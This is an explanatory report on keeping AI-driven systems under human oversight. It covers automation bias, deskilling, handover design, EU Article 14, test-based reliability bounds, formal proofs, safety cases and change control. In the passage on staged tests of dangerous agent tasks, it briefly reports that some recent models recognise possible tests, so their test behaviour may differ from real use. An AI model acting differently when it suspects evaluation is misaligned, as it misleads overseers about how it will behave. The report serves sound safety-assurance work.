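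*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the same pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those, or 0.2% of all assisted readings, a pathologist who had been right without AI adopted its mistake. AI assistance improved readings more often than it worsened them, so it was a clear net benefit in this trial.

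The figures give less reason to rely on the pathologist as a safeguard. In 93 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologist ended up with the same wrong diagnosis, though in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The pathologist therefore got at most 39 of the 120 cases right alone, and switched to the AI's wrong answer in at least 12 of these, or 31%. Some of those diagnoses might have changed on a second reading even without AI.

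The 81 cases also show that a person and an AI model can fail together without influencing each other, because the same samples are hard for both. This is a common-cause failure, so multiplying the AI's error rate by the pathologist's would greatly underestimate how many errors get past both.

Explaining the AI's advice to reviewers may not stop them from relying on it too much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's answer at least leaves a record of when they changed their minds.

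### Colonoscopies after routine AI use

The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight polyps, growths in the bowel, on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after.

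They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at these centres during the same period. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more often male, which tends to raise it. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex,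 but they couldn't adjust for factors they hadn't measured, such as how long each doctor spent looking.

Two further figures make lost skill a less certain explanation. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, nearly as many as before it was introduced, so they were still getting regular practice. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for other factors. If AI had only made doctors dependent on it, one would expect them to find more adenomas with it than they had before. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered both rates.

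Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whose unassisted work had already got worse. Both are plausible, but the study can't confirm either. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, then measure both groups without it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established solution to deskilling.

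Employers can take cheap precautions without waiting for certainty. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' competence before automation, then giving them regular exercises on realistic cases, a minimum amount of practice and periodic recertification. The initial measurement is especially useful because without it a bank would struggle, as the Polish researchers did, to work out what had caused a decline.

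### How a handover fails

Even a skilled operator can receive control too late. Suppose dirt is slowly blocking a reactor's cooling pipes, and a learned controller compensates by opening the cooling valve 5 percentage points further every hour. The valve starts half open, so the temperature stays normal for ten hours and begins to rise once the valve is fully open. If the alarm responds only to temperature, the operator takes over when no spare cooling is left. An alarm that sounds when the valve is 75% open would alert the operator five hours before the valve is fully open.

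The operator then has to work out what is wrong, because the controller was masking the symptoms. Diagnosis takes longer than pressing a button to take over, and it uses up some of the time left before harm occurs. It is therefore better for a person to take over from a stable fallback than directly from a failing AI. For example, the fallback might cut the heating at once, so the operator could spend half an hour finding the blockage.

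Control can also be lost during the transfer between controllers that ISO/IEC describes. If a robot's software gives up control of the arm when it sounds an alarm, and the supervisor is across the hall, nobody controls the arm until the supervisor takes over. If the supervisor starts moving it while the software is still sending commands, the two control it at once. Designers can prevent both problems by keeping the software or its fallback in charge until the person confirms the takeover, and by letting commands from only one source reach the motors at a time.

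Taking over in the middle of an action is particularly dangerous if the new controller doesn't know how much of it is already done. Suppose an insulin pump has delivered three units of a six-unit dose when its software fails, and the screen shows only "dose interrupted". If a nurse then injects the full six units, the patient receives nine in total. The screen needs to show how much the pump has delivered, and this record must survive the software failure.

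Operators also need to rehearse handovers, including at night and halfway through a task. Drills should measure the time from the start of the fault to the safe state, because a drill that starts with the operator already at the controls leaves out the delays most likely to cause harm.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed general law on human oversight. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must make it possible for the overseers to:

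- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

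Requiring a safe state is a strength because it rules out an off switch that replaces one danger with another. The clause on automation bias is weaker because it only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. Awareness may not protect them from it, and a provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. A stricter rule would require evidence that overseers reject wrong outputs in realistic tests.

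These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Machinery Regulation covers machinery separately. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared that month and that the rest were still in development.

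Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using a lending model in November 2027 and does not change its design might never have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### A person in every decision

Requiring a person to approve every decision is most justified when that person knows something the software doesn't. A pharmacist may remember that a patient reacted badly to a drug, and an accountant may have heard that a supplier is closing down. Approval also limits how quickly errors can accumulate. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can approve at most 960 in eight hours, whereas an unsupervised agent might carry out that many in seconds. A customer or patient who is harmed can also question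 the reviewer, who can explain the decision in a way that a model may not be able to.

Some of these benefits don't need a person. A cap on the number of actions also slows a runaway error, costs less than a reviewer, and doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive. A reviewer's local knowledge helps only if they have time to use it, and their explanation of an action is of little use if they approved it without reading it.

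The main objection is that a person's approval makes an unsafe system look safe. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". A hospital that assumed its pathologists would catch 90% of the AI's mistakes in the lung trial would have expected 12 of the 120 to get through, but the pathologists' diagnoses matched the AI's error in 93. The damage is greater if managers leave out other safeguards because a person checks everything.

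Approval can also shift blame to people who had little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible who lack the knowledge, capacity and opportunity to control the outcome can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The Therac-25 operator in Texas, who restarted the machine because of a false reading, was in that position, as is a clerk whose employer allows three seconds per payment and complains about every delay. The employer who set that pace should answer for any error the clerk misses.

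Despite these objections, people should stay involved in decisions that are rare, slow and irreversible, such as closing a customer's account or changing a reactor's temperature range, because a reviewer has time to check the facts independently. For thousands of small, reversible actions, setting hard limits and sending only selected cases to a reviewer protects customers better than requiring approval for every action. It also leaves reviewers more time for important cases.

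An employer can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. It might add 50 wrong payments a month to the review queue and block them at a later step so that no money leaves. If the reviewers stop only 15, any safety calculation should assume that they miss 70% of errors. The employer also has reason to examine the reviewers' workload and the screen they use before blaming them.

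## Evidence before release and control of changes

Before releasing AI-driven software, its owner needs evidence of how well the whole system works, including its limits, monitors and stops. Most of this evidence comes from tests, much as an employer can test a reviewer by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Tests can support only modest claims about rare failures.

### What a clean test record supports

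If software fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

This is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Software that has issued 500 prescriptions without an error could still have an error rate as high as 0.6%, or about 60 errors per 10,000 prescriptions. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, uses the same rule to decide how many tests to run. Showing that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time takes a few hundred runs without damage in each condition.

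One failure in the 500 trials would raise the bound to about 0.95%. If the developer then fixes the fault, strictly speaking the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

Equipment that runs continuously has to meet much stricter targets. Safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3) requires less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Showing that a machine meets this target takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years for one machine. Autonomous cars have the same problem. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND for a car that causes about one death per 100 million miles. Showing this rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles, or 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years. Strigini concludes that such testing can't by itself justify confidence in much longer future operation, so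 assessors also have to use what they knew before the tests began.

A stop function is far easier to test because it only has to work when something triggers it. After 3,000 successful stops in a row, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% per demand, the threshold for SIL 3 on that scale. At two minutes a test, this takes 100 hours. An owner can therefore collect strong evidence that a simple stop outside the model works, even when nobody could collect such evidence for the model itself.

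### When tests differ from use

The 3/N rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 500 prescriptions were ten renewals each for 50 patients. If the software always treats the same patient the same way, there are only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to 6%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that successive decisions by a car's safety monitor may be related, so independence is at best an approximation.

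*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, seeing some failures can allow their confidence in the system to keep growing. One likely reason is that a record with no failures could also come from tests that all repeat the same easy case.

Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a car's monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that gives only the total of four failures does not show whether the car braked needlessly four times or missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even attempts to use such logs cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

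A detailed log can still be hard to interpret. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Investigators have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and their conclusion depends on that simulation.

An agent may also get many more attempts in use than it had in tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) analyses tests that divide a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into steps and start the agent at each one. In the paper's example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tests of each. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

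This record is good enough for at least 169 attempts (tries at a single step) if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. With saved progress, the agent needs to succeed only once at each step, rather than at all four in a row. An owner who lets an agent keep files and notes between sessions may therefore need much more test evidence than one who wipes them.

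These calculations assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the tests, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this assumption. Some recent models often identify their situation as a possible test, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Simulation, fault injection and staged release

Simulation makes long tests practical. A thousand simulated robots running at 100 times normal speed would complete 30 million hours in less than two weeks. Testers can also concentrate on rare dangers. Suppose a worker falls in front of a robot once in 10,000 shifts. If the robot avoids the worker in all 300 simulated falls, the chance of a collision during a fall is below about 1%, so the chance per shift is below about one in a million.

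That result depends on the estimate of one fall in 10,000 shifts, and on simulated falls resembling real ones. It also covers only falls. If the simulated floor is never wet, even 30 million hours provide no evidence about wet floors.

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. Testers might freeze a price feed, cut a network connection or send a robot an old camera image, then check whether the fallback takes over in time. This way they don't have to wait years for the fault to occur naturally.

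Testers can also replay the same faults on different designs, as *ANI-Gamut* does. Suppose they inject the same 200 faults into each of two versions of a stop, and 17 faults cause damage only under the old version while three cause damage only under the new one. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the versions were equally good.

The method works only for faults that testers think of or happen to generate. To catch the problem behind Tandem's insulin pump recall, they would have had to make a phone app crash repeatedly and then watch the pump's battery.

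In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more as evidence builds up, as in Utah's acne pilot. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a way to keep the risk acceptable throughout such a rollout, using safe operation at each stage to build confidence for the next. The size of each step matters. If a trading agent has served 1,000 customers without a serious error, such errors could still affect up to 0.3% of accounts. On that evidence, adding 2,000 customers would put up to about six accounts at risk, while adding a million would put up to about 3,000 at risk.

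*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) would accept some uncertainty at release, provided that feedback from the road reduces it aggressively. This requires failures to appear quickly. For example, a drug that takes six months to cause harm would pass a three-month stage without warning.

Small stages can also miss problems that appear only at scale. For example, the same slight correlation between trading agents could make the gap between purchases and sales a hundred times larger with a million agents, but only about 40% larger with 100 agents.

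### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within a stated range. Testing can't prove this even for a program that reads just eight bytes, because there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes, and restated the expected outcome of each test as a property for Claude to prove.

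According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

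Users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that such a checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again.

Anyone relying on a proof still has to trust the description of the computer and the statement of the property. The researchers modelled each program as a single thread running on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. If that model is wrong, a real program could still crash. The property matters just as much, because an image-decoding library could satisfy the proved property and still display the wrong picture. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the property proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof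 is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

In AI-driven software, proofs are most useful for the code around the model. An engineer could prove that a payment gate never releases a refund of more than $200, whatever the model outputs. This proof wouldn't show that the refund goes to the right customer, because no formula completely defines who deserves one.

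Even a precisely stated property is hard to prove for a large model. In one common type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns, and large models have far more units. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating proofs on the components and interfaces around a model, where engineers can specify correct behaviour. Al-Refai and colleagues found only limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring for agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks.

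### A safety case for a stop function

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects each test, proof or drill to the claim it supports. Here is a short one, with invented numbers, for the stop function of an agent that pays a firm's bills:

- Main claim: if the agent misbehaves, the firm will lose less than $50,000, which it can survive.
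- Argument: the loss can't exceed the maximum payment rate multiplied by the time until payments stop, or $5,000 a minute × 4 minutes = $20,000. This depends on four supporting claims:
  - The agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a minute. Evidence: a proof of the payment gate's code, and a check that the agent has no other route to the bank.
  - An automatic alarm triggers the stop within three minutes. Evidence: 300 planted errors, the slowest of which took 2 minutes 40 seconds to trigger it.
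  - Payments end within one minute of the trigger. Evidence: 300 test stops at random moments, the slowest of which took 35 seconds.
  - The firm can manage without the agent. Evidence: a drill in which staff paid a week's bills by hand.

Setting out the argument like this lets a critic challenge a specific part of it. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence, and Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, a method that addresses defeaters explicitly. Suppose the stop works by revoking the agent's token, but the bank accepts a revoked token for another hour. The agent could then keep paying for 63 minutes and lose $315,000. All 300 test stops could have failed to reveal this delay if staff ran them on a copy of the bank's system that rejected revoked tokens immediately. Blocking payments at the gate would solve the problem.

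The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. The people who write one usually want to release the product, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

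A firm can reduce developers' bias towards reassuring evidence by paying a separate team to look for defeaters (reasons the safety case might be wrong), and by deciding before the tests which results would block the release. Abandoning safety cases wouldn't remove the bias, and would make it harder for outsiders to see where it occurs.

The final estimate of risk should also allow for mistakes in the argument. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong assessments made before operation can be. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

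0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 times the original figure. Refining the analysis would barely change this unless it also made a mistake less likely. An independent hard limit could lower the risk even if the analysis is wrong.

### Why updates weaken old evidence

Changes to IT systems were the largest source of IT incidents at UK financial firms in 2018, according to regulators' data in *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance* (Bakkar, Chakraborty et al., 2021). Knight Capital's losses also began with a faulty installation.

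When programmers change a line of conventional code, they can often work out which functions it affects and retest those. Retraining a model may change all its parameters, so they can't tell in advance which behaviours will change. Suppose the old version of a prescribing model makes ten errors in 1,000 test cases and the new one makes six. The new version is better on average, but five of its six errors might be in cases that the old one got right. Doctors who had learned to check for the old version's errors could miss these new ones.

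Evidence collected before a change can still have some value afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much in an example where a self-driving car's software stays the same but the season changes. Dangerous combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no riskier than winter driving. The calculation uses the least favourable set of starting beliefs that fits the assessor's stated assumptions.

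In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving adds less and less because the assessor's assumptions limit the confidence it can provide. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for future work. The owner of a retrained model would first need good reason to believe that the new version is no worse, which is often what the new tests are supposed to establish.

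Returning to the previous version can be risky too. Bakkar and colleagues describe how a UK bank withdrew a software upgrade in June 2012. The old and new versions were incompatible, and the resulting disruption affected about 6.5 million customers. Most of the bank's systems took until 26 June to recover, and a subsidiary's took until 10 July. Firms should therefore rehearse returning to the previous version before they rely on it as a fallback.

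A gradual update can leave several versions running at once. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises operators to make sure the versions interact safely, and to update and approve the safety case at the end of the change. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) also describes indicators that track whether the claims in a safety argument remain true during operation. For the payment agent, the firm could record the slowest test stop each month and investigate if it approached one minute.

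### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer that had to seek new approval for every update might put off useful improvements. In the United States, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test and release them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

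A plan for software that marks fractures on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners. It could require each new version to find at least 95% of the fractures in a locked set of 2,000 test images and to do no worse than the old version in any age group. The plan would not cover using the software on children for the first time.

The advantage of planning changes in advance is that the manufacturer has to commit to a standard before it knows how a new version will perform. But it could still retrain until a version passes. If a poor version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images.

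Strict change control can delay an urgent repair. The owner can reduce the danger by switching off the affected function or tightening its limits while testing the repair.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) call these plans a starting point. They also want strict version records, monitoring for changes in performance, and agreed triggers for retesting.

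### How few medical devices have outcome trials

The same review, which PLOS Digital Health published in August 2026, looked for public clinical evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
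| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and only three of those had a registered trial. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which doesn't require a new clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found only six randomised trials reported among 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023.

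Doctors and patients therefore usually can't check from public trials whether an AI device improves health. This doesn't show that the devices are dangerous. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered or unpublished studies, and that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. They also didn't compare AI devices with other medical devices, which may have similar gaps in evidence.

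Recalls give some indication of problems after release. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. These figures don't measure injuries, because manufacturers also recall devices for faults that have hurt nobody.

Even a good outcome trial would not fully settle whether a device can be controlled, because patients might live longer on average with a device that still has a rare, fatal fault. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and at least 2,000 afterwards. If no serious device failures occurred, the true failure rate could still be 0.6% with 500 patients and 0.15%, or 150 in every 100,000, with 2,000. A drill would show a hospital more quickly whether its staff would notice such a failure and could treat patients without the device.
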